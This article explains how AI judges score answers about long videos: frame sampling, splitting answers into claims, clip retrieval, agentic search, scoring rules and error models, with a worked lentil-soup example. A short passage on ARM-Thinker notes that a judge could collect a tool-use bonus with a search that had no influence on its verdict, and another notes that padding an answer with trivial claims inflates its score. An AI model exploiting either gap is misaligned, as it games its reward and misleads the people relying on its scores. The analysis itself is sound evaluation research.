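# Video judges that split answers into claims and look up footage to check them

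## Why a judge of video answers usually sees only part of the video

A video judge is an AI model that scores or compares AI systems' written answers to a question about a video. It receives the question, the answers and some form of the video. Such judges exist because free-form answers are harder to mark than multiple-choice ones, which need only a key. Human marking is slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics compare an answer's wording with a reference answer. Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *VideoJudge* that these metrics miss much of what a human marker would notice.

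The verdicts have two main uses. Researchers use them to rank systems that answer questions about video, and developers use them to train models. In training, the model writes several answers, the judge scores each, and the update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A judge used this way is called a reward model. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VideoRewardBench*, add some related uses, such as filtering poor examples out of training data and picking the best of several candidate answers before a user sees any. Islam and Song (2026) point out in *PlaylistEval* that a wrong verdict puts a system in the wrong place in a ranking or pushes a model's training the wrong way. They add that long video has little human feedback to correct these errors, because people cannot watch enough hours.

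### Scoring one answer or comparing two

Judges give verdicts in two formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge scores a single answer. Waheed and colleagues train a judge whose pointwise version writes out some reasoning and then a rating from 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers to the same question.

Pairs of answers can also be used to train a pointwise judge. Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Video Understanding Reward Modeling*, using pairs in which the better answer is known. The model gives the better answer a score r₁ and the worse one a score r₂, and training reduces −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. This quantity is small when r₁ is well above r₂ and large when the order is wrong. Pairs can also be used to test both kinds of judge. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the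 answer known to be better, or gives it the higher score, and guessing yields 50%. Pairwise judges can favour an answer because it comes first or second, a bias that pointwise judges avoid because they score each answer separately.

Waheed et al. and Wei et al. train single-pass judges, and the 28 judges that Zhang et al. test are also single-pass. A single-pass, or holistic, judge views the video or a fixed sample of its frames once and gives one verdict on the whole answer. It may reason at length first, but it cannot fetch more footage as it reasons, so it must check every statement in the answer against the same frames, whichever part of the video the statement concerns.

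### How an hour of video becomes model input

A language model takes its input as tokens, which are small units of text, images or sound. For video, software picks still frames at some rate and turns each into a fixed number of tokens. It also adds the sound, either as audio tokens or as a written transcript.

Google's Gemini software takes one frame of video per second by default. At Google's published rates, each frame uses 66 tokens at low resolution or 258 at high resolution, and each second of audio uses 32. An hour of video at low resolution therefore uses 3,600 × 66 = 237,600 tokens for frames and 3,600 × 32 = 115,200 for audio, or 352,800 in total. Timestamps and other metadata bring this close to Google's rounded figure of 100 tokens per second, or 360,000 per hour. At high resolution, the rounded figure is 300 tokens per second, or 1.08 million per hour. PPC Land (2026), a trade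 publication, reports from Google's own chart that one long-video test used 397,600 tokens per question in the standard mode, which is of the same order as these estimates.

According to Google, models with a million-token context window can take in up to three hours of video at low resolution or one hour at high resolution. But a judge often has to score thousands of answers. Scoring eight answers to each of 1,000 questions about hour-long videos, and processing the video again for each answer, would take about 2.9 billion input tokens even at low resolution.

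When part of a video has to be left out, it is usually frames, because sound takes fewer tokens, especially as text. Someone talking at 150 words a minute says 9,000 words in an hour. At Google's conversion rate of 100 tokens to 60–80 English words, the transcript takes 11,000 to 15,000 tokens.

The common way to drop frames is uniform sampling, which takes frames at equal intervals regardless of the question or the answer. Researchers set a ceiling on the number of frames and spread that many over the whole video. The ceilings vary widely. *VideoNet* (2026), a dataset for testing whether models recognise actions, limits one model to 48 frames and another to 256, in part to save computation. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which describes an open-weight model, sets the limit at 2,048 frames per video. Islam and Song give every judge 128 frames, for collections far longer than an hour.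 The table shows what such ceilings would mean for a one-hour video. The gap between frames is 3,600 seconds divided by the number of frames.

| Setting | Most frames | Gap between frames over one hour |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 in *VideoNet* | 48 | 75 s |
| Judges in Islam and Song | 128 | 28 s |
| Judges in Waheed and colleagues and Wei and colleagues | 180 | 20 s |
| GPT-5.4 in *VideoNet* | 256 | 14 s |
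| Qwen3-VL in its *Technical Report* | 2,048 | 1.8 s |

A stated frame rate may not hold for long videos. Wei and colleagues sample two frames per second but cap the total at 180 frames, so they sample any video longer than 90 seconds at a lower rate.

### What falls between the frames

In an invented example, a one-hour video shows a cook making lentil soup. A system is asked how the cook makes it and answers, "The cook fries two onions in butter, adds the garlic before the tomatoes, and squeezes a lemon into the pot just before serving." Every part of the answer is true, but the squeeze of lemon lasts only four seconds, from 56:24 to 56:28. A judge with 128 frames, evenly spaced from the start, gets one frame from 56:15 and the next from 56:43, so it doesn't see the lemon being squeezed.

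Suppose a false answer differs from this one only in saying "lime" instead of "lemon". Unless a lemon is visible in another frame the judge sees, the judge has the same evidence for both answers. A pointwise judge can give them the same score without misreading anything. A pairwise judge has to choose, and it can go only by the wording or by what cooks usually put in lentil soup. It may well pick "lemon" and be right, but relying on what cooks usually use would make it wrong about a cook who did use a lime.

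The chance that the sampled frames catch the deciding moment depends on how long it lasts. Suppose an event lasts d seconds, the frames are g seconds apart, and the event is equally likely to start at any point between two frames. The chance that at least one frame falls within the event is d/g, or 100% if d is at least g. For the lemon, that is 4/28.1, or about 14%. A one-second event has a chance of under 4%, while five minutes of frying onions will appear in about ten frames. Uniform sampling therefore works reasonably well for checking the setting and long stages of a video, but poorly for checking anything quick. One frame is also not always enough, since the claim that the garlic went in before the tomatoes needs evidence of both moments and their order.

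The event that settles a question about a video can be very short. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Moment-Video*, collected 1,000 questions about brief events and, for 300 of them, marked the start and end of every event that settles the answer. Of these 609 events, 87.7% lasted a second or less. Because they chose questions about brief events, the figure is weak evidence about questions in general, but it shows how short an event the sampled frames may have to catch. They then varied the frame rate for models that answer the questions, not for judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 26.9% at one frame per second to 38.3% at five, and went no higher at eight or sixteen. Removing the frames of the deciding events lowered the accuracy of three other models by 8 to 15 percentage points.

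Missing frames cause only some of the errors. At eight frames per second, human reviewers found enough evidence in the sampled frames to answer at least 278 of the 300 questions, depending on the model. The open-weight models still answered only 21% to 32% of those questions correctly. A model can misread a moment even when the sampled frames include it, and choosing better frames doesn't fix that.

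There is less direct evidence on judges, but it points the same way. Zhang and colleagues gave six judges between 1 and 64 frames from videos of at most ten minutes. LLaVA-Critic-72B, a model trained specifically as a critic, rose from 52.0% to 63.0% pairwise accuracy. General-purpose models gained less, and one judge's accuracy fell slightly, so extra frames help only a judge that can use them. Islam and Song examined 100 pairs that their strongest judges got wrong. In about 15% of them, the system had found the right 30-second stretch of video, but neither of the two frames it took from that stretch showed the deciding moment. The lemon example has the same problem, with a gap of twenty-eight seconds instead of about fifteen.

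### Looking for the footage each claim needs

An evidence-seeking judge first splits the answer into atomic claims, each stating one fact that can be true or false independently of the rest. The soup answer contains four: the cook fries two onions; the cook fries the onions in butter; the cook adds the garlic before the tomatoes; the cook squeezes a lemon into the pot just before serving. For each claim, a retriever ranks clips (short stretches of video with a start and end time) by how well they match the claim's text. A verifier model then examines the best matches and decides whether they support the claim, and the judge computes its score from the four results. If each claim gets one 30-second clip at one frame per second, the verifier examines 120 frames in total, slightly fewer than the 128 in the uniform sample, and about four of the 120 show the lemon. This count assumes the retriever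 finds the right clip, and it doesn't include the work of searching.

A system can search for footage without splitting an answer into claims, and it can split an answer without searching for footage. *Agentic Video Understanding* (Deng, Luo and Liu, 2026) surveys many systems that look at some footage, work out what is still missing and choose what to inspect next. Google added such a mode to several Gemini models in September 2026. According to *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026), the model chooses which stretches to load, at what frame rate, and whether to use pictures, sound or transcript. These systems mostly answer questions rather than judge answers. A judge built on one would no longer depend on a fixed sample, but it could still give a single verdict on a whole answer without checking individual details such as the lemon.

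The practice of splitting answers into claims comes from work on text. In 2023 Sewon Min and colleagues published FActScore, a method for scoring long texts such as biographies written by a language model. It breaks the text into atomic facts, looks up Wikipedia passages for each, and reports the share of facts that the passages support. A biography with 30 of its 40 facts supported scores 75%. This is more informative than a single overall mark because long texts usually mix true and false statements, and the score shows how much of each there is.

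FaithScore, introduced later that year by Liqiang Jing and colleagues, applied the method to images. It first separates the parts of an answer that describe the picture from those that give opinion or background, then breaks the descriptive parts into atomic facts and has a vision model check each one against the image. It needs no search because the whole picture fits in the model's input. Judging answers about long video does require search, as FActScore did with Wikipedia, and the search is harder because the query is a sentence and the material is mostly moving pictures.

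One way around the difficulty is to turn the video into text beforehand. In *MovieRecapsQA*, Shaar, Thymes and colleagues regard the full video as too expensive and too imprecise a source for checking answers, so they break narrated summaries of 60 films into short factual statements. Their judge splits an answer into claims and compares them with the statements and subtitles for the relevant part of the film. The judge doesn't have to search the footage, but it can confirm only what the narrator mentioned or a character said.

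## How a claim-checking video judge works, step by step

Here is the soup answer again, with the wrong fruit and an extra sentence: "The cook fries two onions in butter, adds the garlic before the tomatoes, and squeezes a lime into it just before serving. The lime goes in last because heat would dull its flavour." Wei and colleagues train one single-pass judge with a scalar score head, a final layer that outputs a single number, which can't show that the fruit was the problem. An evidence-seeking judge gives each claim its own verdict, so its output can show which claim is wrong.

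### Turning the answer into claims

A language model usually splits the answer into claims. *OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4.1 to break captions into separate, self-contained, checkable statements, with an average of 5.6 per video caption. On a sample that people had also split by hand, the model's claims had a coverage of 0.92 for video, so they left out a little of the content.

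Judges split answers into claims because one false detail is easy to overlook among several true ones, as *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) argues for text. Yang and colleagues tested this step by removing it from their system. Macro-averaged F1, which gives equal weight to recognising false claims and true ones, fell by 6.6 to 7.9 points across six tasks, more than when they removed any other component. Only two of the six tasks involve video, and the test did not cover searching long footage.

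How finely to split an answer is a matter of judgement. *CRAFT* (Bhosale, Wasi et al., 2026) discourages claims that combine several events, because the whole claim fails if any part lacks support. "The cook fries two onions in butter" therefore becomes one claim about the onions and another about the butter. But "the cook adds the garlic before the tomatoes" has to stay whole, because splitting it into "the cook adds garlic" and "the cook adds tomatoes" would lose the order that the answer asserts.

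Each claim then has to make sense on its own, because the retriever and the verifier may see nothing else. "Squeezes a lime into it" becomes "The cook squeezes a lime into the lentil soup just before serving." A language model might change "lime" to "lemon" when rewriting the claim, because lentil soup usually takes lemon, and the wrong answer would pass. To prevent this, *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* has its splitter copy claims word for word. But copying leaves "it" unexplained, so a video judge needs to replace pronouns with what they refer to and change nothing else.

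The last sentence of the answer mixes observation with reasoning. No footage of this cook can show whether heat dulls the flavour of lime, so the judge doesn't check that part, much as FaithScore leaves out opinion and background in answers about images. "The lime goes in last" is an observation, but it repeats the earlier claim about the lime, so counting both would penalise one mistake twice. A clause that starts with "because" can also be an observation. If the answer had said "because the tomatoes had burnt", the judge would need to check the tomatoes.

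Bhosale and colleagues also label each claim by the type of evidence behind it, such as pictures, on-screen text or speech. If the cook says "now a squeeze of lemon", the judge can use the transcript to settle a claim about the lemon even if the frames don't show it. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (Chen, Mahmood and Dras, 2026) describes a checker called FIFA that also models how an answer's facts depend on one another.

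The soup answer becomes four claims, about the two onions, the butter, the order of the garlic and the tomatoes, and the lime.

### Finding footage for a claim

The simplest method is to show the verifier the whole video again for each claim. Yang and colleagues train a small verifier that works this way, which is reasonable for their video captions because they come from collections of short clips. With an hour of video and a limit of 128 frames, the judge would process 4 × 128 = 512 frames for the four claims in the soup answer, but they would be the same 128 frames each time. The sampling left out the footage of the lemon, and splitting the answer into claims doesn't recover it.

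If the answer cites times, the judge can go straight to them. Bhosale and colleagues built a system that writes reports about news events from several videos and cites a source video and timestamp for each claim. A separate model scores how well the cited footage supports the claim. The system uses these scores to correct its own report, but a judge could run the same check on other reports. *SER* (2026) uses cited times and image regions in a training reward. The weakness is that whoever wrote the answer also chose the evidence for it. They could cite a moment when garlic goes into the pot and tomatoes follow, but leave out that the cook had already added a tin of tomatoes.

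A retriever doesn't need citations. Before judging starts, software cuts the video into clips and gives each an embedding, a list of numbers that lies close to the embeddings of similar content. It computes an embedding for the claim too and ranks the clips by cosine similarity:

cos(v, q) = (v · q) / (|v| |q|)

Here v is the clip's embedding and q is the claim's. The value is highest when the two point in the same direction. *Agentic Video Intelligence* (2025) describes a search tool that returns the k clips with the highest values. It also describes a tool that joins neighbouring clips, because automatic cutting can split one event between them. For example, the cook squeezes the lemon from 56:24 to 56:28. If the software cuts every five seconds, one boundary falls at 56:25, which leaves one second of squeezing in one clip and three in the next.

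A false claim also makes a poor search query. "The cook squeezes a lime into the lentil soup" may match a shot of limes in a fruit bowl better than the moment when the cook squeezes fruit into the soup. Yang and colleagues have GPT-4.1 turn each video claim into a question before checking it. An open question, such as "Which fruit does the cook squeeze into the soup?", would keep the doubtful word "lime" out of the search.

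### Searching repeatedly with Deep Video Discovery

One search may not be enough. *Deep Video Discovery* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that answers questions about long videos by searching them several times at different levels of detail. Before the search, software cuts the video into five-second clips and takes two frames per second, so an hour becomes 720 clips and 7,200 frames. A vision-language model captions each clip and keeps a register of the people and things in the video, including what they look like, what they do and when they appear. The captions, their embeddings and the original frames are stored in a database.

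A reasoning model then explores the database with three tools:

- Global Browse gives an overview. It returns the register and a summary of events relevant to the question, which a model writes from frames spread evenly over the whole video.
- Clip Search compares a query with the caption embeddings and returns the best matches with their times, 16 of them by default.
- Frame Inspect takes a time range and a question, and a vision model answers the question from at most 50 of the original frames.

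After each result, the reasoning model decides whether to reword the query, look more closely at a stretch of the footage, or give its answer. It has to answer after 15 steps.

To check the lime claim, the agent might search for "cook squeezes fruit into pot", get a clip near 56:25, and have Frame Inspect identify the fruit between 56:20 and 56:30. That range contains 20 frames, about eight of them with the lemon. If no caption mentions the squeezing, Clip Search has nothing to match, but the agent could still find where the cook serves the soup and inspect the two minutes before it. Fifty frames over 120 seconds are 2.4 seconds apart, close enough to catch a four-second event.

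Zhang, Jia and colleagues measured what each tool contributes on LVBench, a set of 1,549 multiple-choice questions about 103 hour-long videos. With transcripts and a smaller captioning model, the full system answered 71.9% correctly. Accuracy fell to 69.0% without Global Browse, 63.5% without Frame Inspect and 59.6% without Clip Search. Finding the right clips mattered most, but the system also did worse when it relied on captions without looking at the frames. These figures measure how accurately the system answers questions, not how well it judges answers.

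The difference matters because of a failure that the same study calls the Clip Search trap, in which the agent calls Clip Search more than three times in a row without reaching a conclusion. This can happen when the database lacks the key information, and it accounted for most of the failures when OpenAI's o3 was the reasoning model. Unlike a question-answering system, which can usually assume that the video contains the answer, a judge can't assume that the video contains what a claim describes. If the soup answer had mentioned a bay leaf that the cook never uses, every search would return near misses. A judge therefore needs a rule for when to stop searching and report that it found nothing.

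### Testing the difference between answers with VideoHV-Agent

*Think, Then Verify* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes VideoHV-Agent, a system that answers multiple-choice questions. It uses the candidate answers to work out what to look for before searching. The system captions one frame per second and summarises the captions based on the question. GPT-4o then plays four roles.

The Thinker drops options that are clearly wrong given the summary and rewrites each remaining option as a hypothesis, a testable statement of what must be true in the video if that option is correct. The Judge compares the hypotheses and writes one clue, the smallest observation that would tell them apart. It also rates from 0 to 1 how easily video evidence could separate them. If the rating is below 0.5, the hypotheses go back for rewriting. The Verifier uses the captions to choose a time range, gets more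 detailed descriptions of up to five frames and labels the clue verified, partial or not verified. If the label is partial, the Verifier looks at more frames. If it is not verified, new hypotheses and a new clue are written. The Answer agent makes the final choice.

To compare the lemon and lime versions of the soup answer, the system would need only one clue, which is whether the fruit is a lemon or a lime. It wouldn't have to check the onions, butter or garlic, because the two answers agree about them. This is efficient, but it can't catch an error that both answers share. It is also of little use to a pointwise judge, which sees only one answer and so has no differences to check.

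VideoHV-Agent correctly answered 81.0% of 500 questions about three-minute videos. Accuracy dropped to 78.6% without clues and 76.0% without hypotheses. It dropped furthest, to 74.0%, without the verification labels, because the system then had no signal to look again.

One of the paper's examples shows why a judge's evidence needs checking as well as its verdict. The question is how a woman joins two pieces of cloth, and the Thinker keeps two options: a sewing machine, and a needle and thread. Frames from seconds 3 to 8 show her holding lace near an idle machine, so the Verifier returns "not verified". After looking at seconds 31 to 35, it returns "verified", and the system correctly chooses the machine. But the evidence printed for the later frames repeats the text for the earlier ones, including the statement that the machine is not in use. The final explanation describes fabric moving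 under the needle, but the printed evidence doesn't mention this. The printed evidence therefore doesn't support the verdict, though the repeated text may be a copying mistake in the figure.

Deep Video Discovery and VideoHV-Agent can both act as judges if they take a finished answer as input and output whether the video supports it. Chen and colleagues test them in this role.

### Checking against text with MovieRecapsQA

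Shaar and colleagues check answers against text about the film instead of searching its footage. They use narrated summaries that run for about 11 minutes, while the films average 107 minutes. GPT-4.1 extracts short facts from the narration. One fact from *Fight Club* is that Tyler threatens to destroy the narrator's apartment. The finished dataset has 16,462 facts aligned with 8,231 questions, or two per question.

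A smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, compares the answer's claims with these facts and the subtitles, then gives the answer whole-number scores from 0 to 5 for factuality, relevance and coherence. Factuality reflects how far the facts support or contradict the claims, and relevance reflects whether the answer addresses the question without straying. The main results leave out coherence because the answers are too short to contradict themselves meaningfully. No formula connects the individual claims to any of these scores, so how much each claim counts is left to the model.

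The table compares the sources of evidence and shows how each would deal with the lime claim.

| Source of evidence | Example | What it assumes | Result for the lime claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole video again for each claim | Small verifier in Yang and colleagues | The sampled frames include the deciding moment | Misses the lemon with 128 evenly spaced frames |
| Times cited in the answer | Bhosale and colleagues | The answer cites the right stretch, and nothing elsewhere contradicts it | Sees the lemon if the answer cites 56:24 |
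| Retriever over indexed clips | Search tool in *Agentic Video Intelligence* | The claim resembles the right clip more than other clips | May find limes elsewhere instead |
| Agent that searches repeatedly | Deep Video Discovery | The agent notices poor results and knows when to stop | Can reword the query or inspect the minutes before serving |
| Text in place of the video | Shaar and colleagues | The text mentions the fact | Settles the claim only if the text names the fruit |

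### Giving each claim a verdict

Suppose a retriever has found footage for all four claims. The footage shows two onions in the pan, so the verifier marks that claim supported. Two separate clips together show that the garlic went in before the tomatoes, so it marks that claim supported too. The footage shows a lemon where the answer has a lime, so it marks that claim contradicted. The clip for the butter starts after the fat has melted, and the fat could be butter or oil, so the verifier marks the butter claim "not found", although it is true.

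Not every system separates "contradicted" from "not found". Yang and colleagues treat a claim as a hallucination if the input either contradicts it or doesn't support it. In their full system, three vision-language models check each video claim, a majority vote summarises their judgements, and GPT-5.2 gives the final label based on the vote and the evidence. Their small trained verifier can answer "supported", "unsupported" or "abstain". "Abstain" means only that the small model is unsure, and the claim then goes to the three larger models.

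Bhosale and colleagues label each claim by scoring it from 0 to 1 against its cited footage. A claim that scores below 0.05 counts as unsupported. A claim that scores from 0.05 up to 0.5 counts as weakly supported, and the system tries to extract it again.

These differences matter when someone uses a question-answering system as a judge. In VideoHV-Agent, "not verified" can mean that the clue was badly chosen or that the frames didn't show the relevant action, as in the first round of the sewing example. Treating it as "false" would penalise an answer for a failed search. "Not found" should count more against a claim when the search was thorough and the fact would have been easy to see. Failing to find a four-second squeeze of lemon in a few clips is weak evidence that it didn't happen, but if the verifier has watched the pan continuously and seen only one onion, that is good evidence against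 the claim that there were two.

### Combining the verdicts into a score

Let S be the number of supported claims, C the number contradicted and U the number not found. For the lime answer, S = 2, C = 1 and U = 1. The most common rule, which FActScore uses for text, is the share of claims that the evidence supports:

P = S / (S + C + U) = 2/4 = 50%

This rule, also called precision, treats the true claim about butter and the false claim about lime the same way. Leaving out claims that the judge couldn't settle raises the score to S / (S + C) = 2/3, or 67%, but it also rewards answers whose claims are hard to check.

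Precision ignores what an answer leaves out, so some evaluations add recall, the share of expected facts that the answer gets right. Suppose a complete answer about the soup should contain eight facts: the four in the correct lemon version and four more about the lentils, the stock and the cooking time. The lime answer's two supported claims cover two of the eight, so its recall R is 25%. The usual way to combine the two measures is the F1 score, their harmonic mean:

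F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = (2 × 0.50 × 0.25) / (0.50 + 0.25) = 33%

Checking the claims in an answer can't reveal what is missing from it, so someone has to write a list of expected facts. The MAGMaR 2026 task, on which Bhosale and colleagues test their report writer, uses a reference answer instead. It measures the precision and recall of a report's content against that reference, and of its citations against a list of correct source videos.

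A veto lets one serious error override everything else. For example, the score can be zero when C is above zero and equal to P otherwise. Yang and colleagues define a stricter version for whole outputs, in which a single unsupported claim makes the output a hallucination. A judge that vetoes only serious errors also needs a definition of "serious", since confusing butter with oil matters far more to someone with a milk allergy than confusing lemon with lime does to most cooks.

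The next table applies these rules to the lime answer, the correct lemon answer and a third answer that consists only of "The cook fries two onions." The judge again fails to find the butter.

| Rule | Lime answer | Lemon answer | Onions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims supported | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| F1, with eight expected facts | 33% | 50% | 22% |
| Zero if any claim is contradicted | 0% | 75% | 100% |
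| Pass only if every claim has support | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Three of the four rules rank the onions-only answer highest, although it says almost nothing about how to make the soup, while F1 ranks it last. The strictest rule doesn't distinguish the entirely true lemon answer from the lime answer, because one failed search is enough to reject either.

An answer can also raise its share of supported claims by adding trivial ones. If the lime answer added six safe statements, such as "the cook uses a pot", its share would rise from 2/4 to 8/10, or 80%, even though it still mentions the lime. F1 would rise only from 33% to 38%, because the additions cover none of the expected facts. The veto would still give a score of zero.

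### Fixed pipelines and judges that choose where to look

A judge could run these steps in the same order for every answer, or it could let each result decide what to do next. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, offer a definition that covers both. An agentic judge starts from a state s₀, which contains the answer and any initial context. At each step t, it does the following:

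- It chooses an action aₜ according to a policy π, for instance to retrieve a clip.
- It receives a result oₜ, such as the clip itself.
- It adds the result to its state, giving sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ).

When the process ends at step T, the judge computes its verdict from the final state, ŷ = g(s_T). At least one action must obtain evidence, check something specific or reconsider a judgement in light of another check. Asking several models for an overall score and taking a vote doesn't meet this requirement.

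The policy π determines whether a judge follows a fixed pipeline or chooses where to look. In a fixed pipeline, π prescribes the actions in advance, such as retrieving three clips for each claim, running the verifier on them, and then counting the verdicts. You and colleagues still count this as an agentic judge. In what they call observation-driven revision, the state affects the next action, so a blurred clip of the fruit might lead the judge to inspect the seconds before and after it. In the January 2026 version of their survey, they called judges with predefined workflows procedural and those that respond to intermediate results reactive.

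By this test, Yang and colleagues' system is mostly a fixed pipeline. An abstention changes which models check a claim, but the order of work stays the same. Deep Video Discovery is observation-driven throughout. VideoHV-Agent is in between because its roles act in a set order, but whether it looks at more frames or writes a new clue depends on the Verifier's result. Neither Deep Video Discovery nor VideoHV-Agent is an agentic judge when it answers questions, since You and colleagues exclude general agents that merely act in sequence. They become judges when given an answer to check.

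Deng and colleagues use a different definition, in which a video understanding agent must choose at least one action adaptively. A claim-checking pipeline with fixed retrieval can therefore be an agentic judge under the other 2026 survey's definition but not a video agent under theirs. A fixed pipeline treats every answer alike and is easier to audit. An adaptive judge can recover from a bad first search, but it may examine different footage each time it runs.

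### Training a judge to use search tools

The systems so far mostly use prompts to tell a general-purpose model how to search. A developer can also train the judge to decide when a search is worthwhile. No published judge of video answers appears to have been trained to call clip-retrieval tools yet, but two systems come close.

*ARM-Thinker* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model for answers about images and documents. The model can crop and enlarge part of an image, retrieve pages from a long document, or run one of 19 checks on instructions such as word limits. It alternates between reasoning, calling a tool and reading the result until it reaches a verdict. In one example, which is like the lemon problem but with pages instead of clips, two answers give different postcodes for the address on a complaint form. The model retrieves five pages from the document and finds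 the right postcode on one of them. Without tools, the model relies on a different address and picks the wrong answer.

Training starts with examples of successful tool use, which teach a 7-billion-parameter model the format. Reinforcement learning follows in two stages. In the first, the reward is R_f for following the format, plus R_try if the model calls any tool. In the second, the reward depends on the verdict:

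- A wrong verdict after at least one tool call earns R_f + R_try.
- A correct verdict without a successful tool call earns R_f + R_a, where R_a rewards accuracy.
- A correct verdict with a successful tool call earns R_f + R_a + R_succ.

The last bonus is meant to reward tool use that contributes to a correct verdict, but the formula only checks that a call succeeded, so a judge could earn it with a search that had no influence on its decision. Ding and colleagues report an average improvement of 16.2% on reward-model benchmarks, with the largest gains in retrieving from long documents and perceiving fine detail, both of which would matter for long video. The method doesn't require the judge to split answers into atomic claims, and in the example above the judge compares whole answers.

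The other system, *VR-Thinker* (2025), handles video. It is a reward model that can request new frames or return to earlier ones while it reasons. It keeps only the most recent images in memory so that it can keep requesting frames without exceeding its input limit. But it scores videos that AI systems generate, not text answers about existing footage. To train a judge for the soup answers, a developer could combine the two approaches by replacing ARM-Thinker's page search with a clip search and training on pairs of answers that differ in one detail visible in only a few seconds of the video.

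## How errors in splitting, searching and checking combine

A claim-checking judge can go wrong at every step, and an early mistake limits what the later steps can do. If the search misses the four seconds in which the cook squeezes the lemon, even a perfect verifier can't tell that "lime" is wrong. A simple model of these errors uses three probabilities:

- h is the chance that the search finds the deciding clip, meaning the footage that shows whether a claim is true.
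- s is the chance that the verifier then catches a false claim.
- f is the chance that the verifier then rejects a true claim.

The model assumes that the splitter makes no mistakes, that every claim has the same three probabilities, that claims succeed or fail independently, and that the verifier reports "not found" whenever the search misses.

### Twelve claims, one of them false

Suppose an answer makes 12 claims, one of them false, and that h = 0.6, s = 0.9 and f = 0.05. These values are illustrative, since real retrieval rates depend on the video and the search method. The search fails for 40% of claims, so the judge needs a rule for those claims.

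If "not found" counts as no verdict, the judge catches the false claim only when the search and the verifier both succeed, which has probability hs = 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. The judge rejects each true claim with probability hf = 3%, so on average it rejects about 0.3 of the 11 true claims.

If the judge treats "not found" as unsupported, it rejects a claim whenever the search fails. This raises the chance of catching the false claim to hs + (1 − h) = 94%, but it also raises the chance of rejecting a true claim to hf + (1 − h) = 43%. On average, the judge then rejects about 4.7 of the 11 true claims, so about five out of six rejected claims are true.

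The next table shows the effect of improving one component. Each cell gives the chance of catching the false claim, then the average number of true claims rejected.

| Judge | "Not found" is no verdict | "Not found" is unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| h = 0.6, s = 0.9, f = 0.05 | 54%; 0.3 | 94%; 4.7 |
| Same search, perfect verifier | 60%; 0 | 100%; 4.4 |
| Same verifier, h = 0.9 | 81%; 0.5 | 91%; 1.6 |

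A perfect verifier raises the catch rate by only six points under either rule for missing evidence, while switching rules changes it by 40. Better search is the only change in the table that greatly reduces the difference between the two rules.

### Choosing a rule for missing evidence

Counting "not found" as unsupported makes the judge 40 percentage points more likely to reject this false claim, and 40 points more likely to reject any given true one. This stricter rule catches more errors, but it doesn't make the judge better at telling the false claim from a true one. Under both rules, the judge is h(s − f) = 51 points more likely to reject the false claim than any given true one.

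Suppose the judge compares the answer with a corrected version, prefers the one with fewer rejected claims and breaks ties at random. If it checks the 11 shared claims once and uses those verdicts for both answers, only the twelfth claim affects the comparison, and the judge picks the better answer 75.5% of the time under either rule for "not found". If it checks every claim separately for each answer, chance rejections of the shared claims add noise, and accuracy falls to 69% when "not found" counts as no verdict and to 58% when it counts as unsupported.

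The rules differ more when the answer invents an event. A clip can disprove the lime claim, because the footage shows a lemon, but no single clip can disprove a claim about a bay leaf that the cook never uses. A judge that treats "not found" as unsupported will always catch the bay leaf claim, while a judge that treats it as no verdict never will. In this model, the search finds nothing for 40% of true claims and 100% of invented ones, so an empty search is evidence against a claim, but not strong evidence.

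One remedy is to search again with different wording before applying either rule. If the second search were independent of the first, h would rise from 0.6 to 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. The stricter rule would then reject about 2.2 true claims instead of 4.7, but the judge would need to run about five extra searches per answer. The real gain is likely to be smaller, because a vague caption, for example, may cause both searches to miss the same clip.

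There is some experimental evidence on withholding a verdict, but it comes from text rather than video. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 social-media rumours into 1,169 smaller claims and had people mark the news sentences relevant to each. Two models then labelled a test set of the smaller claims as true, false or unverified. One labelled 35% of them "unverified" and identified only 4% of the false claims. The other labelled 16% "unverified" and identified 31% of the false claims.

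Akhter and colleagues conclude that withholding a verdict passes on less error than giving a wrong one, but the experiment doesn't show that caution improved the final verdicts. When a third step used these labels to judge whole rumours, with the marked sentences as evidence, it scored 0.584 with the cautious model's labels and 0.596 with the bolder model's, and the scores varied widely between runs.

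### Errors that come together

Whether the claims are independent affects the chance that a whole answer passes, but not the average number of rejected claims. Suppose all 12 claims are true and the judge passes only answers with no rejections. If the claims are independent, the answer passes 0.97¹² = 69% of the time when the judge gives no verdict on claims it can't find footage for, and 0.57¹² = 0.1% of the time when it marks them unsupported. But if all 12 claims concern the same short scene, one search may determine whether the judge has evidence for any of them. In that case, a judge that marks claims without footage as unsupported passes the answer 0.6 × 0.95¹² = 32% of the time. It still rejects the same number of true claims on average, but the rejections are concentrated in fewer answers.

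Search and verification can also fail on the same claims, because a brief or dark moment is hard to find and to read. Suppose half the claims are easy, with h = 0.9 and s = 0.98, and half are hard, with h = 0.3 and s = 0.82. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.9. If the judge treats "not found" as no verdict, it catches 88% of false easy claims but only 25% of false hard ones. Its overall rate is 56%, close to the 54% predicted from the averages, so its poor performance on hard claims isn't visible in the overall rate.

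Splitting adds another source of error. The developers of *VetScore* (2026), a system for checking long answers about veterinary medicine, found splitting problems in 11 of 120 passages they inspected. The splitter slightly changed the meaning in five, only partly split three, left unclear references in two, and produced an uninformative claim in one. Correcting the splits changed the scores of the affected passages by 0.07 on average. If the splitter accidentally fixed the false detail in the 12-claim answer as often as it changed the meaning here (5 in 120), the chance of catching that detail would fall only from 54% to 52%.

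Small splitting errors matter more when one claim can decide the result. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) points out that a bad split can make the overall verdict wrong even if the verifier judges every resulting claim correctly. Claims that the splitter leaves too large cause errors in the checking itself. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that the system tended to accept compound claims when the evidence supported only part of them. A video verifier could likewise accept "the cook fries two onions in butter" after confirming only the two onions.

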